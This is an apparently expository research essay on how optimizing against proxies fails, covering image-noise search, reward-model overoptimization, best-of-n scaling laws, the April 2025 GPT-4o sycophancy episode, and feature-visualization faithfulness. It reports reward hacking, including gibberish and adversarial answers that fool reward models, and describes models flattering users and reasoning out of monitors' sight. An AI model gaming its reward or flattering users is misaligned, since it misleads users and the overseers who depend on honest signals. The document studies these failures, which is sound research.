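1. Draw ordinary random noise and split it with a wavelet transform. For each 2×2 block, the transform computes one broad value, half the sum of the four numbers, and three values for the differences between them. A block of 1, 3, 0 and 2 has a broad value of 3.
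2. Repeat the split on the broad values, for J levels in all. Each level leaves a quarter as many broad values, so J levels divide their number by 4ᴶ. At SDXL's usual picture size, the noise has 65,536 numbers, and with J = 4 only 256 broad values remain.
3. Freeze all the differences.
4. Draw ten sets of broad values from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Combine each set with the frozen differences, generate the picture and score it.
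5. Keep the five best sets found so far, and move the mean and variance of each broad value to match them.
6. Draw ten more sets and repeat until the budget runs out, usually after 200 pictures. Then draw the final noise from the resulting distribution.

Freezing the differences keeps the search from adjusting the fine part of the noise. It doesn't blur the picture, because the generator still turns the full noise into fine detail.

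The main argument for the method is efficiency. Ye and colleagues derive an approximate rule that the effect of changing a wave in the starting noise is proportional to that wave's typical strength in the generator's image codes. By their measurements for SDXL, a wave 16 times finer would have about a sixth of the effect. Most of the computation in a search over all the noise therefore goes to adjusting numbers that have little effect.

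With a budget of 200 pictures, the new method raised the Aesthetic Score on SDXL from 5.22 to 6.55, compared with 6.35 for keeping the best of 200 random pictures. On FLUX.1-dev, it raised the score from 6.19 to 7.03, compared with 6.80 for the best of 200. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, however, it scored 6.11, slightly below the 6.19 of a method that repeatedly copies promising partial pictures.

Spectral Evolution Search differs from direct noise optimization in using no gradients as well as in freezing the fine noise. For the score, an ablation on SDXL separates the two changes:

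| Search method | What it changes | Aesthetic Score |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary | Broad values | 6.49 |
| Evolutionary | All the noise | 5.96 |
| Evolutionary | Differences only | 5.84 |
| Evolutionary | Random subspace as small as the broad values | 5.66 |
| Random sampling | Broad values | 6.28 |

With the same evolutionary method, searching only the broad values raised the score considerably, and having fewer numbers to search does not explain the gain. But randomly sampling the broad values did no better than randomly sampling all the noise, which scored 6.35. The broad values probably help mainly by letting an evolutionary search learn from a few dozen trials, rather than by giving access to better pictures.

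No such ablation exists for proxy gaming. Ye and colleagues claim that freezing the fine noise blocks the adversarial patterns that gradient methods exploit. In their appendix, they show images from direct noise optimization breaking down as PickScore rises, and they attribute this to high frequencies. But that method also differs from theirs in using gradients and in adjusting the noise added late in sampling, which can probably affect fine detail more directly because few steps remain. Either difference could explain the breakdown.

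The ablation hints that dropping gradients matters more, at least for short searches. Evolutionary searches that could change the fine noise ended with lower scores, so they evidently found no easy way to exploit the reward there in 200 tries, though a gradient-based search might have.

The appendix also reports that pictures optimized for one reward generally scored higher on four others than pictures from competing methods. Direct noise optimization was not among those methods, and no people rated the pictures. Four of the five rewards derive from CLIP, and Hong and colleagues found that two of these, HPS and the Aesthetic Score, are barely sensitive to structural errors, so all five scores could rise even if the pictures contained such errors.

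Many of the hacks people have noticed are also broad, affecting large parts of a picture rather than fine details. Examples include oversaturated colors, oversized letters and empty backgrounds. The method has no penalty for unusual broad values, and their mean moves away from zero during the search. The method could still turn a black duck white if the reward were brightness.

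## Optimizing language models against reward models

How badly a search can game a language reward model depends largely on which answers the search can reach. The smallest useful search space contains only single tokens. Larger spaces contain every string of tokens or every readable answer. Most developers search among the answers that an existing language model tends to write.

### Scoring every one-token answer

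In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) needed no optimizer because they scored every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Ten reward models each scored every token in their own vocabulary, including word fragments, computer code and emoji. Models built on Llama 3 had about 128,000 tokens to score, and those built on Gemma 2 had 256,000. The models had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and nine ranked in the top twenty on RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models. The 2026 study that traced such preferences to pretraining reused this method.

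Two reward models from the same developer, one built on Gemma and one on Llama, gave their highest scores mostly to sensible words such as "wonder" and "imagination". Even a perfect search over single tokens finds nothing like static in these two models. The Gemma model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words about violence, and the Llama model gave many of its lowest to fragments of code. Both also gave very low scores to words for some minority groups. The researchers suspect that these words appear in the training data mostly in answers that raters rejected.

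The researchers compared the models with people using data from EloEverything, a website where visitors had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and ideas, drawn from more than 7,000 items. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The average between two reward models was 0.55, which means they ordered about 78 percent of item pairs the same way. The average between models and people was 0.29, or about 65 percent. Five models ranked "unconditional love" first, but one ranked "sports bra" first and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

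Part of the gap between models and people may arise because the website's visitors saw pictures, answered a slightly different question, and were not a representative sample. But the models all received the same question and still disagreed with each other. Among the 100 items that people ranked highest, the correlation between models and people was only 0.19. Correlations tend to shrink over a narrow range, but optimization depends most on accurate scores near the top.

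The reward models gave the tokens "depends" and "impossible" high scores as answers to both "the best thing ever" and "the worst thing ever". If an evasive answer raises the score on any question, an optimizer is likely to exploit it.

Common English words also tended to score higher than rare ones, and the relationship was significant in all ten models for "the best thing ever", eight for "the greatest" and seven for "the worst". Because common words tend to be more positive, the researchers adjusted for each word's emotional tone. The effect was then significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst", so the bias is clear for "worst" but weak for "best".

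A reward bias toward common words is a particular problem when the search starts from a language model, which already favors them. Suppose the reward includes a term a·log p(y), where p(y) is the reference model's probability for answer y. The best distribution under a KL penalty is proportional to p(y)·exp(βr(y)), so this term raises p(y) to the power 1 + aβ. With aβ = 0.5, an answer that was ten times as likely as another becomes about 32 times as likely. Christian and colleagues suggest that the bias may contribute to the generic style of many chatbots.

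### Strings and readable answers

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026, *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*) searched the space of all strings and found gibberish that averaged +43.78 on a leading reward model, compared with +17.48 for GPT-5's answers and −3.42 for random tokens.

Restricting the search to text that a language model would write removes most such strings, but many failures remain. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to write answers that one reward model scored above average and a second scored very low. They call the method Adv-RM. An answer counted as a success if the targeted reward model preferred it to an ordinary answer but human judges preferred the ordinary one. Four judges rated 50 pairs for each method:

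| Targeted reward model | Adv-RM | Ordinary reward training, continued too long |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 18% |

The reward models had different weaknesses. The 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, the 70-billion one to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the 340-billion one to answers without punctuation. Bad answers that scored high on one model seldom scored high on the others, so an ensemble of all three might have caught many of them. But the search finds only answers that two reward models score differently, so it cannot find errors that both share.

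A search designed to find failures finds them easily, but ordinary reward training has no such aim. Bukharin and colleagues report that answers from models overtrained in this ordinary way were often still good, with minor quirks such as excessive formatting. An automatic judge can also miss failures. When the language model Llama 405B replaced the human judges, Adv-RM's success rate against the 70-billion-parameter model fell from 83 percent to 24 percent.

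Disagreement between reward models was a useful sign of bad answers among those Adv-RM produced, where its correlation with a gold score was −0.70. Among ordinary answers, the correlation was almost zero (−0.05). A variance penalty in an ensemble may therefore help mainly after a search has left ordinary text, and may only add noise before then.

To repair the reward models, they then added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each marking an ordinary answer as better than an adversarial one from Adv-RM, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, their search no longer found successful attacks. Language models trained against the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained against a conventional one, but the best quality they reached was only slightly higher.

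Adversarial training mainly gave developers more time before quality fell, which is mostly useful to those who can't reliably tell when to stop. The whole process took about three times as much compute as standard training. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made results worse, possibly because the adversarial answers were too similar.

### Best-of-n sampling

Developers usually search near a reference model instead of over all readable text. The simplest method is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the reference model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. This leaves the weights unchanged but changes the distribution of answers that users see, and the KL divergence between the new and old distributions has a simple formula.

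Let u be the share of the reference model's answers that score lower than a given answer. For a random answer, u is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. For the best of n, the density of u is n·uⁿ⁻¹, because any of the n answers could be the best and the other n − 1 must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density under the new distribution:

KL = log n + (n − 1) · average of log u

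For the best of n, log u averages −1/n, so

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula assumes that no two answers tie. It gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for n = 60,000, so generating 60 times as many answers moves the search only 4.1 nats farther from the reference model.

Best-of-n also cannot make any answer more than n times as likely as it was, a limit that KL divergence does not express. If one answer in a billion is adversarial, the best of 1,000 will be adversarial at most once in a million prompts, however high such answers score. The tilted distribution has no such limit, because the factor exp(βr) can be as large as the reward allows. This is why images with a prior probability of 10⁻⁹ could dominate in the three-image example.

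The other common method is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, whose ideal result is that tilted distribution.

### How the true score rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, 2022) measured what happens as each method moves a language model away from the reference model. Because human ratings were too expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They optimized against a proxy and recorded the gold model's score.

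In both methods, the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the gain in gold score:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the weight on the reward. A larger α means a steeper initial gain, and a larger β means an earlier decline. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at 6.25 nats, or n of about 1,400. The gain would disappear at 25 nats, which takes about 200 billion answers per prompt, so best-of-n is hard to push to complete failure. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

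These curves are empirical and have no derivation, but Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using results up to n = 1,000 and then found that it predicted the gold score up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve cannot be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

With larger proxy reward models, the gold score declined later and more gently. Training the proxies on more data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons they did little better than chance. The size of the language model being optimized mattered less than one might expect. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

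In these experiments, a KL penalty did not raise the gold score at any given distance from the reference model. It only made training settle at a shorter distance, much like stopping early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also advise against using KL divergence to compare methods, because reinforcement learning moved much farther than best-of-n for the same gain. A model's answers can drift without affecting the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can affect it a lot.

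Some later methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods also overoptimize. With GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard, the curve used for reinforcement learning fit their results with half the error of a quadratic curve. The problem persists without an explicit reward model because the preference data are still a proxy for what people want.

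Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one for a simplified case in which the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in true quality cannot exceed

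σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term in the minimum comes from the fact that M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and carry no information about any others. About 2pM of those are relevant to the prompt, and the best of N draws from a bell curve is roughly √(2 log N) standard deviations above average.

Preference data therefore have sharply diminishing returns. If p is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million roughly doubles the logarithm, which raises the limit by only about 40 percent. Letting K grow much beyond log(pM) also makes little sense, because the comparisons cannot support further gain.

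Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and n up to 8,192. For their smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 57 percent for M. But log M without the square root explained 99.0 percent, so for that proxy the data support slow growth much more strongly than the exact formula. With larger proxies, the square root fit significantly better. The theory assumes ideal use of the comparisons, in which case the true gain levels off and never falls, so it predicts the height of the peak but not the decline that follows.

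They also cite two follow-ups from 2025. Huang and others reduced overoptimization by making the selection more pessimistic, and Laidlaw and others analyzed the trade-off between reward and distance from the reference model. They say such work takes the reward model as given and does not address how far its training data allow a search to go.

### When rare errors are very large

The limit σ√(2K) follows from the identity behind the tilted distribution. Since KL(q‖q_β) cannot be negative, any distribution q within K nats of the reference model has an average score of at most

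(K + log Z)/β

for every positive β. If the scores follow a bell curve with mean 0, then log Z = β²σ²/2, and choosing the best β gives σ√(2K). At 5.9 nats the limit is 3.4 standard deviations, and the best of 1,000 answers comes close to it, with an average of 3.2.

This argument fails if Z is infinite, which happens when the scores have a heavy tail, meaning that very high scores become rarer more slowly than any exponential function. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty then gives no protection. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.)

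Their proof moves a little probability to answers with enormous scores. Suppose the chance that a reference answer scores above t is 1/t³, and a new distribution raises that chance to 10/t without changing anything else about the answers on either side of t:

| Threshold t | New share above t | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in average proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | about 15 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | about 15 |
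| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | about 15 |

The proxy gain stays the same while the divergence shrinks toward zero. Replacing the 10 with a number that grows slowly with t makes the gain grow without limit, and the divergence still shrinks toward zero. Average quality does not improve if the enormous scores are errors and true quality has no heavy tail of its own, because almost all answers are the same as before.

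This doesn't work with a light tail. If the chance of a score above t is e⁻ᵗ, raising that chance to 10/t takes close to 10 nats of KL divergence when t is large, and a higher threshold doesn't reduce that amount.

The theorem shows that such a distribution exists, but it doesn't show that training would find it. In the last row of the table, the reference model gives high-scoring answers once in 10¹⁸ attempts, so a training run that learns from sampled answers would probably never produce one. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. One safeguard is to cap the reward, as Zhou and colleagues' software does for images, because a bounded score has no heavy tail. But a capped reward can misrepresent the goal. For example, an agent that trades stocks under one would have no incentive to avoid very large losses.

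Kwa and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result. If the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the true quality of the optimal policy grow without limit. When both follow bell curves, a fixed share of every proxy gain is real:

variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of error)

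If the two variances are equal, half of the proxy's gain is real at every level of optimization. The proxy overstates progress, but more optimization never makes the true result worse.

That does not match the curves of Gao and colleagues, in which the gold score eventually fell. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, since whatever earns an answer an undeserved score, such as padding, may also make it worse. To show how much the assumption of independence matters, they describe a case in which true quality follows a standard bell curve and the proxy is exactly right except for answers of middling quality, between −1 and 1, where its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. These errors are light-tailed and average zero, yet almost every answer with a very high score is of middling quality, so selecting for high scores cannot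 push average quality above 1.

### Measuring the tails

Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models for heavy tails, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. They used both to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 2. The score distributions looked light-tailed, except for Starling's on random tokens, which was ambiguous. The Llama 2 texts are better evidence because the theorem concerns scores under a realistic reference model.

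Sampling gives little information about extreme scores, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's texts, and Llama gave it a log probability of about −1,340. A model that produced this sequence 1 percent of the time and otherwise wrote like Llama would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, and its average score would rise by about 0.019. At the same KL divergence, a search could raise a normally distributed score by up to five standard deviations, so exploiting this error would be a very poor use of the KL budget.

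The gibberish found in 2026 shows that a reward model can have far more extreme errors than this search found in Starling, although different reward models use different scales. Kwa and colleagues had warned that a stronger search might find such errors. But extreme scores produce a heavy tail only if they are common enough under the reference model. Suppose a string of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000, scores 26 points above ordinary answers, which is about how far the gibberish outscored GPT-5's answers. Producing that string 1 percent of the time would require about 10 nats of KL divergence from the reference model and raise the average score by only 0.26 points.

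So the extreme scores weaken the case for relying on a mild penalty, although they do not overturn the finding of light tails. Under the tilted distribution, the string in this example becomes more likely than a typical answer of the same length once β exceeds a finite threshold, and a higher score lowers that threshold. Adv-RM's answers are probably a greater concern, because a language model is far more likely to repeat a prompt or leave out punctuation than to write gibberish.

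### Length

Much of the gaming that developers see in practice requires no improbable text at all. If the reference model shows some habit in a share a of its answers, then raising that share to b requires a KL divergence of only

b log(b/a) + (1 − b) log((1 − b)/(1 − a))

provided that the answers with the habit, and those without it, keep their relative probabilities. A rise from 8 percent to half, like the one Eisenstein and colleagues saw in list formatting, requires only 0.6 nats, slightly less than picking the best of four answers.

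Writing long answers is probably the best-known habit of this kind. In the lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert explains that average users prefer longer answers because they seem more thorough and trustworthy. Gao and colleagues had already noticed optimized models writing very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. A likely reason is that longer answers are better over the range in the training data, and the reward model extends the trend beyond the point where it holds.

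*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying problem as compression. People judge an answer by many qualities, such as accuracy, tone and safety, but training reduces these to a single number. That number still reflects simple features that correlated with approval, such as length and deference, and it is easier for a model to produce more of these than to reason better.

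Benchmarks have the same weakness. Lambert recounts that in 2024 a 7-billion-parameter model appeared to beat GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers, although it was nowhere near as good in real use. AlpacaEval and another benchmark added corrections for length. In April 2025, Meta advertised the second-highest score on Chatbot Arena (now called Arena) for its Llama 4 Maverick model. The score came from an unreleased version that wrote long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji, and the released version later ranked far lower.

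Correcting for length does not prevent overoptimization. The 2024 study of direct alignment methods added a length correction to the training objective. This changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but the win rate still fell with further optimization, and the correction may have worsened the decline. Presumably the search then relied on other features. A length penalty can also remove useful content, because longer answers are sometimes better. Lambert mentions that the model Starling Beta rose ten places on Chatbot Arena with longer answers, and he thinks the extra length did help readers.

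Lambert distinguishes this kind of failure from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and poorly on new ones. An overoptimized model also scores well on new prompts when the same reward model scores them, so this test will not reveal the problem.

### Flattery

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Lambert quotes an example in which a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and the model called this "incredibly powerful". OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

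The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so how much the ratings contributed remains uncertain.

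Nearly every check before release missed the failure. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and trusted the positive results.

The user trial was a weak check on this error because its measures included the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in the reward. If flattery gets undeserved approval during training, it will probably get it in the trial too.

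Keeping the model close to a reference model would have helped only if the limit had been very strict. If the reference model flatters the user in 5 percent of its answers, making it flatter in every answer takes a KL divergence of log 20, or 3.0 nats, about half of what best-of-n uses at n = 1,000. In the tilted distribution, flattering answers become more likely than all others combined once their extra reward times β exceeds 2.9. By contrast, the gibberish string in the earlier example had a log probability of about −990, so producing it every time would take about 990 nats. A penalty strong enough to prevent the flattery would also block most useful changes, because many of them require a shift at least as large.

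A prior on fluent text cannot exclude flattery, padding or false confidence, because all three are ordinary human language and any good model of that language gives them substantial probability. To reduce them, developers need a score that detects them or people who notice them. OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block a launch over such behavior even when user ratings look good.

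## What a readable visualization proves about a network

Researchers refined feature visualization until its pictures looked right to people. They had few other ways to judge the results, because nobody knows in advance what a unit inside a network detects. Readability thus became a proxy for faithfulness, which means that the picture shows what the unit responds to in ordinary images. Pictures can become more readable without becoming more faithful, because a better model of what photographs look like makes every picture more recognizable, even one that misrepresents the unit.

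Zhou and colleagues distinguish unreadable visualizations from ones that are unfaithful to the network, but they count a visualization as faithful if it strongly activates the feature. The search is designed to increase that activation, and static can increase it too. A readable image that strongly activates a unit can still mislead people about what the unit does when the network is in use.

Offert describes a case where this may have happened. Gabriel Goh applied the generator method of Nguyen and colleagues to open_nsfw, a Yahoo network that separates pornographic images from others. The images for the least pornographic end of the scale showed hills, streams and other pleasant scenery. Goh concluded that Yahoo had probably used such scenes in training as examples of acceptable pictures. He may be right, but the generator had also learned from photographs, and it might produce scenery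 whenever a search steers it away from people. We can't tell from the pictures alone which explanation is correct.

### Comparing activations inside the network

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, devised a check that doesn't depend on how a picture looks. If a visualization of the "cat" unit shows the features the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate much the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. They tested this on Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet), using the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues. They visualized units in the last layer because each stands for a known class.

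For a pair of images, they ranked all the activations in a layer by size and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Photographs then set the scale:

score = (v − d) / (s − d)

Here s is the average correlation between photographs of the same class, d is the average between photographs of different classes, and v is the average between visualizations and photographs of the same class. Suppose two cat photographs correlate at 0.30, and a cat photograph and an airplane photograph at 0.20. A cat visualization that correlates with cat photographs at 0.22 then scores 0.2. A score of 1 would mean that the visualization resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble each other.

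Comparing every pair of photographs in all 138 layers and sublayers would have taken about 1,800 years of computing. The researchers therefore chose ten classes at random, made ten visualizations of each, and compared a sample of the pairs. The score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the network. In those layers, a visualization of a cat was about as similar to cat photographs as a photograph of a pizza was. The score rose in the last third, but that is weak evidence that visualizations and photographs share a path through the network. The search had maximized a unit in the last layer, so activity in the layers just before it had to change in ways that excite that unit.

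A score near 0 means little in the earliest layers, where two cats may be hardly more alike than a cat and an airplane. It is more troubling in the middle layers, where Olah and colleagues had described units that respond to parts of objects.

A reviewer asked whether visualizations fail only because they are unlike the photographs the network trained on. Geirhos and colleagues recomputed the two baselines with other collections of photographs, including NINCO, which contains no ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same NINCO class were still much more similar to each other inside the network than visualizations were to photographs of their class. Unfamiliar subjects therefore don't explain the result, but unfamiliar style still might, because NINCO contains only photographs. Line drawings would be a useful comparison, because if drawings that the network classifies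 correctly also scored near 0, a low score would be weak evidence that an image lacks the right features.

### Causes that don't look like photographs

Olah and colleagues never wanted their pictures to match photographs in every respect. They wrote that "optimization isolates the causes of behavior from mere correlations." On this view, a cat visualization should leave out the sofa and the carpet, so it should not excite the units that respond to them.

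The rank correlation check could give a low score to a visualization that isolates what causes a unit to fire. Suppose a layer has 500 units and 10 of them drive the cat unit. If photographs and visualizations both excite those 10 the most, and their activations in the other 490 are unrelated, the rank correlation is only about 0.06, even though the visualization has isolated the cause perfectly.

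This defense works only if the visualization activates the cat unit through the same ten units as a photograph does. If it uses other units, it shows a cause that may never operate in a photograph. The published check gives all units equal weight. To distinguish the two cases, one could weight each unit by its contribution to the cat unit before comparing activations, much as VITAL does when it matches images to photographs.

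The result also comes from the last layer of a single network, Inception-V1, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that other networks may behave differently. Inception-V1 may be an unusually difficult case. Cammarata reports in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, that almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent were. But "easy to interpret" is again a judgment of readability, so the improved network might still fail the check.

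Some later methods should score better. MACO, for example, did better than the Fourier method on a related measure, the distance to class photographs in intermediate layers. A high score would be weaker evidence for VITAL than for other methods, because VITAL optimizes something close to what the check measures.

An image can also pass the check and still mislead. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a unit that responds only to grass, in a network trained on photographs where every cow stands on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would follow the same path through the network as the photographs, and a viewer would conclude that the unit detects cows.

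Someone who controls a network can also deliberately make its visualizations misleading while hardly changing its behavior on photographs, as Geirhos and colleagues showed.

### What the highest and lowest points leave open

Even a perfect visualization shows only the input at which a unit's response peaks. Geirhos and colleagues studied how well someone could predict the unit's response to a new input after seeing the inputs with the highest and lowest responses and the values of those responses.

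An example with two pixels shows the difficulty. Let each pixel have a brightness between 0 and 1, and consider two possible units:

f₁ = 0.1 + 0.9x₁ − 0.1x₂

f₂ = 0.9 + 0.1x₁ − 0.9x₂

Both units respond most, at 1, when the first pixel is bright and the second dark, and least, at 0, when the pixels are reversed, so their visualizations are identical. But f₁ depends mainly on the first pixel and f₂ on the second, so when both pixels are bright, f₁ is 0.9 and f₂ is 0.1. Someone who has only the visualizations and guesses 0.5 is off by 0.4 for either unit, and any other guess is further off for one of them.

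Guessing halfway between a function's lowest and highest values is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that for neural networks, and for several simpler kinds of function, no way of interpreting the inputs that produce those two values guarantees a smaller error. For any function and any rule for interpreting its extremes, another function of the same kind has the same extremes, and the rule is wrong about that other function by at least half the range on some input.

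| What is known about the function | Can the extremes predict its value at a new input? | Can they tell whether that value is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a trained neural network | No | No |
| Its slope has a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It is a patchwork of weighted sums | No | No |
| It only rises, or only falls, as the inputs increase | No | No |
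| It is convex (it curves upward everywhere) | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | Not in general | Not in general |
| It is a weighted sum of one input plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

For convex functions, the guaranteed error may be smaller, but it is at least a quarter of the range. For functions of one input with a limited slope, prediction fails whenever the slope limit is at least twice the average slope between the two extremes. Low slope limits tend to go with adversarial robustness. This is some theoretical reason to trust visualizations of adversarially trained networks more, although nobody has shown that a real network's slope limit is low enough.

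The guarantee that the theorem rules out is very demanding, because it has to hold for every possible input, including static, and a single badly predicted image breaks it. The row for trained networks also adds little to the row above it. The definition allows any training data, and every network perfectly fits the data it would generate itself, so the two rows cover nearly the same functions. The definition does not require real photographs or gradient descent. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are simple functions, which training could easily produce, but they leave open how often it does.

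They also note that the argument extends to photographs. Two functions can share their ten highest points and behave quite differently nearby, so studying the ten photographs that activate a unit most strongly also guarantees nothing about how it responds to other images. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer photographs to synthesized images, and it doesn't show that either is useless in practice.

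Even in a well-behaved unit, the input that produces the highest activation can leave out much of what the unit responds to. Cammarata describes a language-model neuron that responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines and other technology of the period. A search for the highest activation would probably return only the Titanic.

### What people can predict

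In 2021, Borowski and others tested whether visualizations help people predict what excites the units that training produces. Participants studied images synthesized to excite a unit as much and as little as possible, then chose which of two photographs excited it strongly. Geirhos and colleagues recount that participants did better than chance, but did better still after studying photographs that excited the unit. The task was also fairly easy, because one of the two photographs produced an extremely high activation and the other an extremely low one.

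In a second experiment that year, Zimmermann and others tested the claim that optimization isolates what causes a unit to respond. They found no evidence that a widely used visualization method gave people a better causal understanding of a unit than simple alternatives did. This is a serious problem for synthesized images, because their main advantage over photographs was supposed to be that they show only what the unit detects, such as a bird without the branch it sits on.

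The choice of method may matter, since MACO's images helped participants in the study by Fel and colleagues. But that study compared them with people who had seen no visualization, so photographs might have helped just as much.

Geirhos and colleagues see no conflict between their theorem and people's success with feature visualizations. They argue that a viewer's assumptions may happen to suit one unit, but would then mislead the viewer about another unit with the same visualization. That error matters in practice only if the other unit exists in some trained network.

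Geirhos and colleagues investigated which units people can understand, using ratings of 84 units in Inception-V1 from a study by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel. For each unit, they ran activation maximization starting from photographs that already activated it, and measured how much the gradient changed direction between steps. People understood units better when the gradient changed direction less at the start of the search (a rank correlation of −0.36). The relationship weakened over longer stretches of the search, and a different measure, of how straight the whole path was, had almost no correlation with the ratings (0.02). Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence very preliminary.

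Prediction is a harder test than the ratings many studies use, including the ratings of ADAPT's texts, because people can see an obvious but wrong pattern or miss a real one. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7 percent of a language model's neurons interpretable. In preliminary audits of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 percent have one main function. Both the models and the tools had changed, and he attributes part of the earlier confusion to weak tools. One tool used only the text before a word, so it couldn't show that a neuron was detecting that "boat" came next.

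### Translating activations into text

Some newer tools describe a language model's activations in words instead of searching for an input that produces strong activations. These descriptions are almost certain to be readable, because a language model writes them, and it writes fluently whether or not it is right.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain networks completely and toward work that can improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that recent models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who monitor only what a model writes may miss problems. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve and deploy methods that inspect activations directly.

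Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool of this kind that puts activations into words. It consists of two models that begin as copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer receives the list of activations, h, that the original model produces at one token, and writes an explanation, z, of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only z and tries to recover h. Training reduces the average of

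‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstruction. The researchers report the share of the variation in h that the reconstruction captures, which is 0 if it always returns the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. Their tools reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This score doesn't reward text for being readable or true. The text is readable mostly because the researchers first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked it to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage, and they acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. A KL penalty also helped keep the text readable. In some early runs without this initial training, the text became garbled even as the reconstruction improved. The summaries act as a prior, much like a generator trained on photographs, and make the output look like an explanation whether or not it is correct.

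### How often the explanations are wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the explanations contain false claims about the passage at a "substantial rate". That rate stayed roughly level through training while the proxy, the reconstruction score, rose. Most of the false claims were at least related to the passage's subject. For instance, one explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

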